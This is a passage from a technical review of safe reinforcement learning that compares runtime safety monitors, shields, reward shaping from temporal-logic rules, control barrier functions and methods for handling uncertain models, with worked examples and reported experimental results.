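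Replacement needs only one safe action, but that action may do little to further the agent's goal. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the substitute. It can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent values most. The last option changes the learned behaviour least.

Projection stays closest to the agent's choice, but it leaves the system at the limit of what is safe. After one second with an inflow of 0.6, the tank is full and the monitor allows no more inflow. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row likewise soon left the agent with almost no choice of action. Small numerical errors also made some of the optimisation problems unsolvable, so projection needed its own backup.

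Designers can add a penalty to any of these methods by deducting something from the reward whenever the monitor intervenes.

### What the learner should record

A learning algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If the agent proposed an inflow of 0.8 and the tank received 0.6, the algorithm could store either number as the action. Krasowski and colleagues list four options for what to store, all of which use the real next state.

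| Option | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.8 | the real reward |
| Adaption penalty | 0.8 | the real reward minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0.6 | the real reward |
| Both | 0.8 in one record, 0.6 in another | with the penalty for 0.8, without it for 0.6 |

Recording 0.6 as the action accurately describes the tank, and recording 0.8 with the real reward accurately describes the tank and monitor together, because the monitor turns a proposed inflow of 0.8 into 0.6. Krasowski and colleagues show that this combined system is itself an MDP, in which an unsafe proposal has the same consequences as its replacement.

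Which record works better depends on the algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns from its own recent choices and adjusts how likely it is to repeat them. If the record contains an action that the policy would almost never have chosen, the adjustment is wrong. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning or soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from actions that its policy did not choose. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore has on-policy algorithms store the proposed action and lets off-policy ones store either, with the monitor treated as an expert to imitate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not distinguish between the two types and recommends that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, learn from the executed action and not only from the rejected one. The experiments below show that this is risky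 for PPO.

With masking, the proposed and executed actions are the same, but Q-learning needs one change. It normally values a state by the best action available there. With a mask, the maximum must cover only the safe actions:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ that are safe in s′.

Otherwise, a state could look attractive because of an action the agent can never take.

### Which combination learns best?

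Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times from different random starting points. All methods used the same set of safe states, which allowed for random disturbances.

No agent with a safeguard broke the safety rule, while the agents without one still broke it occasionally after training. On the drone task, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. Adding a penalty gave the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which exceeded the average for the agents without a safeguard. Recording the safe action helped with projection but hurt with replacement.

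The damage was greatest with PPO. On the pendulum, discrete-action PPO agents that trained with projection and recorded the safe action still needed correcting in 28% of steps after training, while those that trained with a penalty needed no corrections.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions and penalizing the agent for them as a simple first choice, and recording the safe action only with off-policy algorithms. Their evidence comes from two small stabilization tasks. In these tasks, safe behavior mostly earns high reward too, unlike in cruise control, where falling behind the car ahead is safest.

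Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues distrusted earlier comparisons, so they ran a larger one in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). When they repeated published studies with the original code, they found that some had given the monitored agents easier starting positions or tuned only those agents' settings. Almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they corrected for these differences.

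In one study, 880 agents were trained with PPO or SAC to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Each of the 88 set-ups had ten agents, and each agent was tested 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. In the docking tasks, the craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The main safety rule in these tasks was a speed limit that fell as the craft got closer.

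Recording the corrected action made PPO perform much worse. On the pendulum, where the maximum score is 1,000, agents trained this way scored 851 with the monitor on and 307 with it off, while other PPO agents scored about 988 in both cases. In the docking tasks, agents trained this way almost never succeeded.

Hamilton and colleagues ranked the set-ups by how well the agents performed without a monitor. The best set-up trained agents without a monitor and penalised violations, which is possible only where violations do no harm, such as in a simulator. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a monitor and penalising the agent for each intervention.

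### Does the agent come to depend on the monitor?

An agent that has always had a monitor may never learn to behave safely without one. Hamilton and colleagues switched the monitor off after training and concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on it, partly by chance. None of the PPO agents trained on the pendulum with an ordinary monitor became dependent. The table shows the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking. A switching monitor hands control to a backup controller at the last moment, while a correcting monitor makes the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps the craft safe. An explicit monitor uses a safe set calculated in advance, and an implicit one simulates the backup controller during the run.

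| Monitor in training | Penalty? | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Average steps that broke a speed rule, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, explicit | no | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Switching, explicit | yes | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Correcting, explicit | no | 96% | 23% | 127 of 137 |
| Correcting, explicit | yes | 93% | 80% | 153 of 391 |
| Switching, implicit | no | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
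| Switching, implicit | yes | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Correcting, implicit | no | 96% | 19% | 115 of 124 |
| Correcting, implicit | yes | 95% | 77% | 156 of 364 |

Hamilton and colleagues looked for dependence on the monitor in falling rewards and success rates, but these measures can miss it. The agents in the first row docked about as often without the monitor as with it, but without it they were speeding for two-thirds of the way. When the monitor was on, it intervened in an average of 242 of 349 steps.

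In every case, a penalty raised the success rate of agents run without a monitor, but it eliminated the speeding only with the explicit switching monitor. The penalty worked better in three dimensions. There, agents trained with an implicit switching monitor and a penalty docked 89% of the time with the monitor on and 92% with it off, and they broke a speed rule in about one step per run.

Small differences in these results mean little. Hamilton and colleagues repeated the set-up without a monitor in training for each of the four monitor types. When these agents were tested with the monitor off, its type should have made no difference, but the share of successful dockings ranged from 68% to 93%. The study also provides little evidence about off-policy algorithms, since agents trained with SAC rarely docked in any set-up, perhaps because the rewards had been designed for PPO.

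### Why unsafe proposals persist

An agent can come to depend on the monitor because projection turns different unsafe proposals into the same action. The tank receives an inflow of 0.6 whether the agent proposes 0.7, 0.8 or 1. All three proposals lead to the same reward and the same next state, so the agent has no reason to prefer 0.7 to 1, or to stop making unsafe proposals. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

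Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated reward. For the tank, the estimate is flat above 0.6, so a policy that has drifted to 1 gets no signal to return. Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfect estimate always has these flat regions. An imperfect estimate may happen to slope slightly there, which can help.

Another design treats the projection as the last layer of the agent's network, so the algorithm can calculate how changing the proposal affects the executed action. For proposals above 0.6, a change has no effect, so the slope is again zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same best achievable reward. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the network, but with suitable remedies this design could match or beat the other.

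The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w · (proposed action − executed action)². If the monitor replaces proposals of 0.8 and 1 with 0.6, the first is penalized by 0.04w and the second by 0.16w, so the reward again varies with the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues and Hamilton and colleagues instead deducted a fixed amount for each intervention. This makes a proposal of 0.8 worth less than one of 0.6, but gives the agent no reason to prefer 0.7 to 1. Any penalty also changes the agent's goal, and if w is too large, the agent may give up reward to avoid triggering the monitor.

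Some agents need less correction as they train. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent planned the path of a drifting car, and a safety filter changed its plans heavily early in training and much less later. The evidence is three sample episodes. A filter that rarely intervenes may still be essential when it does.

### Keeping the monitor on

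One reply to the objection is that the agent's dependence on the monitor doesn't matter, because the safety proof never covered the policy alone and the monitor should stay on. *Safety Filtering While Training* makes this argument for its own experiments, and *FAITH* (2026) builds a method around it. The *FAITH* agent trains and operates behind a filter and receives no penalty, so that it can focus on the task and adapt to the interventions. However, the filter is a trained neural network, so *FAITH* doesn't offer the kind of proof that ModelPlex does.

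*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a permanent filter need not reduce performance. Its "perfect filter" works like a shield built from a winning region, but it also handles continuous states. It keeps the system in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever, and it changes only actions that could lead out of that set. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside this set, that rewards are bounded and that the environment doesn't change over time. Under these conditions, an agent that learns the best policy with the filter on, and keeps the filter afterwards, achieves as much reward as the best safe policy.

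The filter makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so finding the best policy with the filter in place is the same as finding the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues tested this on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Their agents had no violations during training and by the end performed at least as well as agents without a filter.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter and describes what an agent can eventually achieve. A monitor derived from a cautious model also blocks some safe actions that the best policy may need. Even with a good filter, the agent may be far from the best policy when training stops, as the cruise-control results suggest.

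Removing a monitor can also make an agent worse at its task. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents chose both a command and how long to hold it, aiming to send as few commands as possible. When the researchers removed both the monitor and its penalty, the average time between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart with a pole. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. In another variant, with a fixed holding time, the system was safe, but the monitor switched to the backup controller in 80.6% of steps on the pendulum.

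When the model monitor rejects a step, Justified Speculative Control lifts the restrictions on the agent's actions and lets it choose freely. Until then, masking has kept the agent from trying the forbidden actions, so its Q-table may hold only initial values for them. The agent therefore loses the monitor's protection in the situations where it has the least experience.

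## Can the degree to which a rule is met guide learning?

A model monitor gives the same verdict whether a car has strayed slightly or far from what the model allows, so the agent can't learn from it which way to correct. A number that measures how well or badly the agent meets a rule carries more information. Researchers have used such numbers both as rewards and as limits on the agent's actions, and the resulting guarantees differ greatly.

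### The robustness score

The basic statements of signal temporal logic (STL) have the form h(x) ≥ 0, so "the distance d is at least 2 metres" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. The formula G[0,5](d − 2 ≥ 0) means that this holds now and at each of the next five steps.

Every STL formula φ has a robustness score ρ. A program calculates it by starting with the basic statements and working outwards.

| Formula | Score at time t |
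|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(xₜ) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ ("always") | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ ("eventually") | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |

"Always" takes the minimum because it is a long chain of "and"s, and "eventually" takes the maximum because it is a long chain of "or"s. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes the score as a signed distance from violation. A positive score means the signal satisfies the rule with a margin, and a negative score means it breaks the rule.

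Suppose a robot has to stay at least 2 metres from a person for the next five steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (metres) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| d − 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The score is the smallest number in the last row, 0.3. The robot could have been up to 0.3 metres closer at every step without breaking the rule. If the distance at step 3 had been 1.8 metres, the score would have been −0.2. With "eventually" instead of "always", the original trace would score 2.0.

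The sign of the score is reliable, but its size depends on the choice of units. Suppose the rule also limits the robot's speed to 1 m/s, and the robot reached at most 0.9 m/s. The speed margin is 0.1, so the combined score falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The same margin is 0.36 in kilometres per hour, which would leave the combined score at 0.3. The choice of units therefore matters to an agent that tries to maximise the score, but not to a monitor that checks only the sign.

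### Rewarding progress through the automaton

LTL has no margins to measure, but an algorithm can still reward an agent for progress towards satisfying a formula. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) runs the rule's automaton beside the MDP and rewards the agent when the automaton reaches certain states. It uses Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if it visits particular states infinitely often. The method therefore covers all of LTL, including rules such as "the robot docks again and again, forever", which no monitor can decide and no shield can enforce.

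Suppose a warehouse robot must keep visiting the shelf and the dock and never enter the stairwell. The algorithm keeps a list of the places the robot still has to visit.

1. At the start, the list contains the shelf and the dock.
2. When the robot reaches the shelf, it earns a fixed reward and the algorithm removes the shelf from the list. Staying at the shelf earns nothing more.
3. When the robot reaches the dock, it earns the reward again, and the list now contains the shelf.
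4. If the robot enters the stairwell, the automaton enters a state from which it can never accept the trace, and the rewards end.

The agent chooses its action based on both the state of the world and the state of the automaton. The automaton's state serves as memory, which the agent needs because the right move in the middle of the corridor depends on whether the shelf or the dock comes next. The agent only has to observe labels such as "shelf" and "dock", so nobody has to supply transition probabilities or the kind of abstraction that a safety game requires.

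*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) gives a fuller version of the theory. With a finite number of states and a suitable discount factor, Q-learning with this reward converges to a policy that satisfies the rule with the highest possible probability. If no policy can satisfy the rule, Q-learning converges to one that visits as many of the required sets of states as possible. Convergence requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. For continuous states, Hasanbeig and colleagues use neural networks and offer only experimental evidence.

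If the discount factor is too low, the agent can learn to prefer a risky shortcut to a safe route. Suppose the robot can reach its rewarding cycle by a safe route of 10 steps, or by a shortcut of 2 steps that ends in the stairwell 40% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of the cycle's value and the shortcut 0.6 × 0.9² ≈ 0.49, so the agent learns to take the shortcut. With a factor of 0.99, the figures are 0.90 and 0.59, and the agent learns the safe route. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, state that the discount factor must be sufficiently close to one for a similar method. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only at steps that earn a reward, so that the length of the route no longer matters, though their 2018 experiments used a fixed factor of 0.9.

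The method still performed well in those experiments. On a 5-by-5 grid, the agent had to keep visiting two areas and avoid a third. It learned to do this in 50 iterations, while an earlier method based on a different kind of automaton took 600. In a difficult version of *Pac-Man*, the agent found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning never found one.

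Rewards that arrive only at accepting states can be too rare to learn from. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2022) adds potential-based shaping, which gives each automaton state a potential that depends on its distance from acceptance. At every step the agent receives the new potential minus the old one, so it gains reward for moving towards acceptance, loses the same amount for moving back, and gains nothing overall by going in circles.

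### Unsafe exploration

The guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training, so the robot still has to enter the stairwell to learn to avoid it. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, acknowledge this and add a method they call safe padding. The agent observes which nearby states are unsafe and keeps an estimate of where its actions lead. It uses both to calculate the risk of each action over the next few steps, and avoids any action whose risk reaches a fixed threshold. In an unfamiliar state it considers only the action with the lowest estimated risk, and it considers more actions as it gains experience there.

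| Experiment | Training episodes | Ended in an unsafe state, without padding | Ended in an unsafe state, with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid with a narrow bridge | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| *Pac-Man* | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

On the grid, padding also reduced the training time from 500 episodes to 170. The *Pac-Man* results are less clear because, according to the paper's text, the first win without padding came at 80,000 episodes, but its table shows a 47% success rate over 20,000 episodes.

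Padding resembles a probabilistic shield but has no comparable proof, because it relies on the agent's own risk estimates. On the grid, the agent initially estimated that its moves always succeeded, although 15% went in a random direction. The threshold was 0.82, a very high risk to accept on a real machine. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose it for illustration and recommend a conservative value in unknown environments.

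### Rewards from hybrid-system monitors

ModelPlex monitors consist of equations and inequalities, so they too can produce a score. Fulton and Platzer used such a score in JSCQ, a variant of Justified Speculative Control. After the model monitor rejects a step, the unrestricted agent's objective is to reduce the distance between the current state and the states consistent with the model. If the tank's level should be 9.9 and the sensor reads 9.97, that distance is 0.07.

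Fulton and Platzer compared the two versions in the cruise-control simulation. The table gives the number of starting states from which the learned policy crashed. The percentages are probably the chance of a disturbance at each step, as in their earlier experiment.

| Perturbation | Original method | JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

At 5% the difference was negligible, and at 50% JSCQ had 17% fewer crashing states. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary. They report one figure per setting and don't report how much results varied between training runs, so even the difference of seven may be due to chance.

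Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, use the controller monitor instead and apply its score throughout training. They replace "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum, as in STL. A true equation has no margin and scores exactly 0, so taking the minimum would hide any improvement in the rest of the formula. They therefore ignore an equation that holds and score one that doesn't as minus the size of its error. They prove that the monitor accepts actions with a positive score and rejects those with a negative score. A score of 0 can mean either if the formula mixes strict and non-strict inequalities.

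At a level of 9.4, the tank's monitor allows flows from −1 to 0.6 litres per second. The score of a flow f is the smaller of f + 1 and 0.6 − f. An inflow of 0.5 scores 0.1 and an inflow of 0.8 scores −0.2. A flow of −0.2, halfway between the limits, has the highest score, 0.8. An agent that maximised this score would slowly drain the tank, even though its task was to fill it.

To avoid such overcautious behaviour, Qian and Mitsch ignore positive scores. The agent receives its ordinary reward when the monitor accepts an action, and the ordinary reward plus the negative score when the monitor rejects it. The agent can still gain by breaking the rule. If the ordinary reward is 2 points per unit of inflow, raising the flow from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.4 points, while the negative score subtracts only 0.2. Qian and Mitsch therefore deduct an additional point for every violation, which would raise the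 penalty for this action to 1.2 points. They can also rescale parts of the score so that, for example, speeding counts for more than exceeding the assumed braking force.

The experiment used a simulated car that had to drive as fast as possible through zones with speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. The monitor came from a verified model of train control. Training with the monitor-based reward converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a hand-written reward. But the agent with the hand-written reward also had a learning rate ten times as high, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the difference is due to the reward.

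Most agents kept a larger gap below the speed limit than the baseline agent did, but some still broke the limit when the next zone had a lower one. In another set-up, Qian and Mitsch changed the monitor to favour reaching each zone's limit by the end of that zone. With extra weight on speed, the agent drove close to 80 km/h at the end of the second zone and entered the 40 km/h zone too fast. This shows that a monitor's formula can influence what an agent learns, and that a reward can easily produce a violation.

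Potential-based shaping doesn't solve this problem. Its main attraction is that it can speed up learning while, in theory, leaving the best policy unchanged. For the same reason, it can't make the best policy safe if the original reward favours speeding. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield to deal with the remaining violations.

### Limits that the agent cannot trade away

A hard limit does not require a carefully chosen penalty or experience of violations, because the agent's reward does not affect which actions the limit allows.

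*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces STL tasks in this way from the first training episode. The tasks go beyond avoiding danger. For example, a drone may have to visit a moving charger every few minutes while it learns to survey an area.

The method uses control barrier functions. Such a function b assigns a number to each state, and the agent should stay in the states where b ≥ 0. At every moment, the controller may use only actions that satisfy

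db/dt ≥ −c · b,

where c is a positive constant. As b approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if such an action is always available. For the robot that has to stay 2 metres from a person, b could be d − 2. With c = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from a distance of 6 metres and at 0.5 m/s from 3 metres. At 2 metres it may not approach at all.

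For a task with a deadline, Yüksel and colleagues let b measure spare time:

b = τ − (distance to target + target's top speed · τ) / (agent's top speed − largest disturbance).

Here τ is the time left. The fraction is the travel time if the target moves directly away throughout that time. Suppose a drone has 90 seconds to reach a charger 30 metres away. The charger can move at 0.5 m/s, and the drone can fly at 1 m/s after allowing for wind. The worst-case distance is 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 75 metres, so b is 15 seconds. If the drone hovers and the charger stays still, b falls to zero after 30 seconds, and the drone must then fly straight to the charger.

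Unlike the robustness score, which measures how well a trace has gone, this b measures whether the agent can still meet the deadline. It therefore serves the same purpose as the invariant in a hybrid-system proof or the winning region in a safety game.

When there are several tasks, the program first finds an order in which the agent can complete them, preferring orders with fewer repeated visits because they leave more time for learning. It then calculates a b for each task, including the worst-case travel time between targets, and enforces the condition for the smallest b. This is why Yüksel and colleagues call the functions sequential. At each step, an optimisation program finds the smallest correction to the agent's action that satisfies the condition. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, records the corrected action, which is reasonable for an off-policy algorithm.

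Yüksel and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal region and stay there while meeting one of two STL rules. They repeated the training ten times, with 300 steps in each episode.

| Rule | Satisfaction rate during training |
|---|---|
| Visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps | 99.56% |
| Reach target 1 within 60 steps and target 2 between steps 150 and 180, stay 10 steps at each, and visit a charger in every window of 110 steps | 95.2% |

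Both agents earned less reward than an agent without a rule, because they had to keep leaving the goal region. A reward-based agent might have skipped the charger for this reason.

The rates are below 100% because the program relaxes the condition by a slack ε, with a large penalty, when the agent's top speed makes the condition impossible to satisfy. Yüksel and colleagues prove that b never falls below −ε/c, and they interpret this as a maximum delay of ε/c time steps. With a slack of 0.2 and c = 0.1, the agent would be at most two steps late. However, the program chooses ε during the run, and the theorem doesn't bound it in advance. In the experiments, most failures were late visits rather than missed ones.

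The proof also assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction, which suits a small drone better than a car. Although the learning algorithm needs no model, the safeguard needs the top speeds of the agent and its targets and a limit on the disturbance.

### Keeping the worst-case score positive

Beirami and Islam use the robustness score itself as a limit. Their agent controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 and must hold a set airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. The STL rule requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of the set speed for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second flight. At 510 feet per second, the error is 2% and the score is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

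The shield needs a forecast of the speed and an estimate of how wrong the forecast might be. Beirami and Islam get the estimate from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works in three steps:

1. Fit a simple formula that predicts the next speed from the present speed, engine power and throttle.
2. Compare its predictions with flights that were not used to fit it, and record the errors.
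3. Find the number q that 70% of these errors do not exceed.

A new speed should then lie within q of its forecast about 70% of the time, however the errors are distributed, as long as new flights resemble the recorded ones.

At each step, the shield calculates the lowest score that each throttle setting within reach could produce over the next six steps, or 0.6 seconds, given any speed in the forecast interval. Suppose the forecast is 520 feet per second. If q is 3, the speed could reach 523, which is an error of 4.6% and a score of 0.004, so the setting is acceptable. If q is 8, the speed could reach 528 and the score could be −0.006, so the shield checks for another setting. Among the settings with a positive worst-case score, it is meant to choose the one that restricts the agent least. If there are none, it chooses the setting with the highest worst-case score.

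Beirami and Islam trained the agent once with proximal policy optimisation and then tested it under increasingly difficult conditions, with 20 flights for each combination. The table gives the share of flights that satisfied the rule.

| Conditions | Required accuracy | Agent alone | With a rate limiter | With the conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
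| Mild disturbances | 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate disturbances | 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong disturbances | 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The paper calls the middle method a "rule-based STL shield", but it only limits how quickly the throttle can change and never evaluates the STL formula. Under the strongest disturbances, the agent alone succeeded in 12 of 20 flights, the middle method in 15, and the conformal shield in 19. The difference between the two safeguards could easily be chance, but the difference between the conformal shield and the agent alone is more convincing. Both safeguards had the same average score of 0.017 in these conditions, so an average can hide how often the score is negative.

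The shield was conservative, which slowed the agent's response to a new target speed. When the target changed from 500 to 450 feet per second, the agent settled at the new speed in 2.3 seconds without the shield and 6.3 seconds with it. Otherwise the reward and the rule hardly conflicted, because the reward also favoured speeds close to the target. The test was therefore easier than the one with the chargers, where the agent had to give up reward to obey the rule.

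The success rates may make the statistical guarantee look stronger than it is. The 70% coverage applies to a single forecast, but the shield chains six together. If the errors were independent and the intervals didn't widen, the speed would stay inside all six only about 12% of the time. The calibration flights were also flown under normal conditions, whereas the hardest test used a different aerodynamic model. Engineers can widen the conformal prediction interval to allow for such a change, but only if they know a limit on how much the conditions will differ.

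## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong?

Every safety theorem so far assumes a correct model of the environment. Model monitors detect errors in the model only after the fact, prediction monitors cover only disturbances within a fixed bound, and Justified Speculative Control offers no guarantee once the model has failed.

Assuming a correct model is still standard. Heck and colleagues state that their 2026 framework requires full knowledge of the MDP. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, object that a shield's assumptions about braking power or tyre friction can become false as parts wear out or engineers redesign the machine. Engineers could assume the worst case for each quantity, but bounds wide enough to cover large changes make a shield overly cautious.

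Stolz and colleagues propose a remedy for changes that engineers know about. They link the shield to the engineers' other models of the machine, so that changing one of those models updates the shield. In their simulation, a robot must stay farther from each obstacle than its braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is its mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If a redesign doubles the mass, the braking distance doubles, and the software recalculates the shield. The learned controller needs further training, because no formula can update it in the same way.

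Often, though, nobody knows exactly how the model is wrong. Three methods therefore prove safety for a set of possible models.

### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, extend Justified Speculative Control to a finite set of models. Each model has its own safety proof in dL, its own controller monitor and its own model monitor. Their method, model update learning, repeats three steps:

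1. Discard every model whose model monitor rejects the last change of state.
2. List the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models allow.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose an action from this list, carry it out and learn from the result.

Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s can command a deceleration of 4 m/s², but its brakes may be worn. In one model the brakes deliver the full deceleration, and in the other they deliver half. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop under the first model and 25 metres under the second, so at the start it has to allow for 25. After one second of full braking, its speed should be 6 m/s under the first model and 8 m/s under the second. If it is 6 m/s, the agent discards the model with worn brakes and can use the shorter stopping distance from then on.

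By the safety theorem, if one of the initial models is accurate, every state the agent reaches obeys the safety rule. An accurate model, in the same sense as for Justified Speculative Control, is consistent with every change of state, so it stays in the set. The agent takes only actions allowed by all remaining models, including the accurate one, so the accurate model's safety proof covers the run even if the agent doesn't know which model that is.

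The algorithm can't check that the set contains an accurate model. If the brakes deliver 70% of the command, the car's speed after one second is 7.2 m/s. Both monitors reject this, so no models remain. An empty set of models forbids nothing, so the list in step 2 then contains every action, and the agent chooses from it without a guarantee. A wrong model can also stay in the set for a long time. If the road freezes and the car hasn't braked since, its motion may still fit a dry-road model.

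Engineers could add a broad model in which the brakes deliver anything from half to all of the command. This model would be consistent with the 7.2 m/s, and the theorem would apply. But no observation within that range could rule it out, so the agent would have to allow for the 25 metres forever.

The method also needs at least one action that all the remaining models allow. Fulton and Platzer include this requirement in their definition of a valid learning process but don't prove that it holds. It holds for the car, because full braking is the safest choice under both models. It might fail if one model predicts that a pedestrian will step left and another predicts that the pedestrian will step right.

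### Changing a model without losing its proof

The candidate models come from verification-preserving model updates, which are procedures that take a model and its safety proof and return a changed model with its own proof. This is possible because users of KeYmaera X can write a proof as a script, which a program can edit along with the model. An update typically changes the differential equations, since these are assumptions about the world, and then derives a matching controller from the new equations and the safety rule.

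| Update | Change to the model | Change to the controller or proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a parameter | Replaces a symbol, such as the maximum braking force, with a measured value | Makes the same replacement in the proof |
| Approximate a worst case | Replaces a worst-case bound with a closer approximation | Adds steps that prove the approximation is still a bound |
| Add a disturbance | Adds a noise term to the equations | Widens the controller's safety margins and adjusts the proof |
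| Let an obstacle move | Makes a fixed obstacle move in a circle | Keeps the agent away from the whole circle |
| Learn linear dynamics | Finds differential equations that fit recorded data | Calculates a safe controller and produces a new proof |

One kind of model update doesn't need an initial model, but it has to search exhaustively through possible equations and works only for some linear ones. Fulton and Platzer recommend updating the model before the system runs, because changing a model and its proof takes a lot of computation. Engineers therefore have to anticipate how the model might be wrong.

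### Experiments that eliminate models

Eliminating a wrong model gives the agent more freedom, so the agent can benefit from choosing an action just to test the models. In the active version of the method, it sometimes chooses an action for which the remaining models predict different results. Fulton and Platzer prove that the probability of eliminating a particular wrong model approaches 1 if the number of actions is finite and every state has an action that is safe under all models and distinguishes the wrong model from the accurate one.

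Without such an action in every state, a useful experiment can prevent a better one. In their counterexample, the agent chooses once whether a quantity x starts at 0 or 1. Under the three candidate models, x then stays constant, grows by 5 per second, or grows at a rate equal to its own value. Starting at 1 would distinguish all three, but starting at 0 can only distinguish the second from the other two, because x stays at 0 under both of them. This doesn't make the agent unsafe, because a wrong model that hasn't been ruled out only adds restrictions.

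Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control. An unknown factor, which could change between episodes, multiplied the relative acceleration of the two cars. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the new method had no crashes and earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which had 204 crashes. The theorem predicts no crashes here because the candidates included the right form of the equation. In the other case study, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The agent restored the full set of models between the two parts of the task. For both studies, the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs don't cover the code that ran.

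### Unknown quantities inside the proof

A finite list of models is poorly suited to a quantity that can take any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the unknown quantities in the safety proof as symbols. One proof then covers all their possible values, and the shield allows more actions as measurements narrow the range.

In their example, a train at position x with speed v has to stop before position e. The agent commands an acceleration u, but the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where the gain θ and the offset φ are unknown constants. The shield permits a command to accelerate if

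x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ e.

Here T is the longest time between two decisions. The highest acceleration the command might produce is a, which is u times the upper bound on the gain, plus the upper bound on the offset. The braking rate the train can rely on is b, which is the braking command B times the lower bound on the gain, minus the upper bound on the offset. The formula adds the distance the train covers before the next decision to the distance it then needs to stop.

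Suppose B is 2, u is 1, T is 1 and the speed is 10, all in matching units.

| | Wide bounds | Narrow bounds | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain θ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1 |
| Offset φ | at most 0.2 | at most 0.05 | 0 |
| Highest acceleration a | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Reliable braking rate b | 1.4 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Distance before the next decision | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Braking distance after that | 46.4 | 33.3 | 30.3 |
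| Track needed to accelerate safely | 57.1 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

With 50 units of track left, the shield blocks the acceleration under the wide bounds and permits it under the narrow ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from the braking distance.

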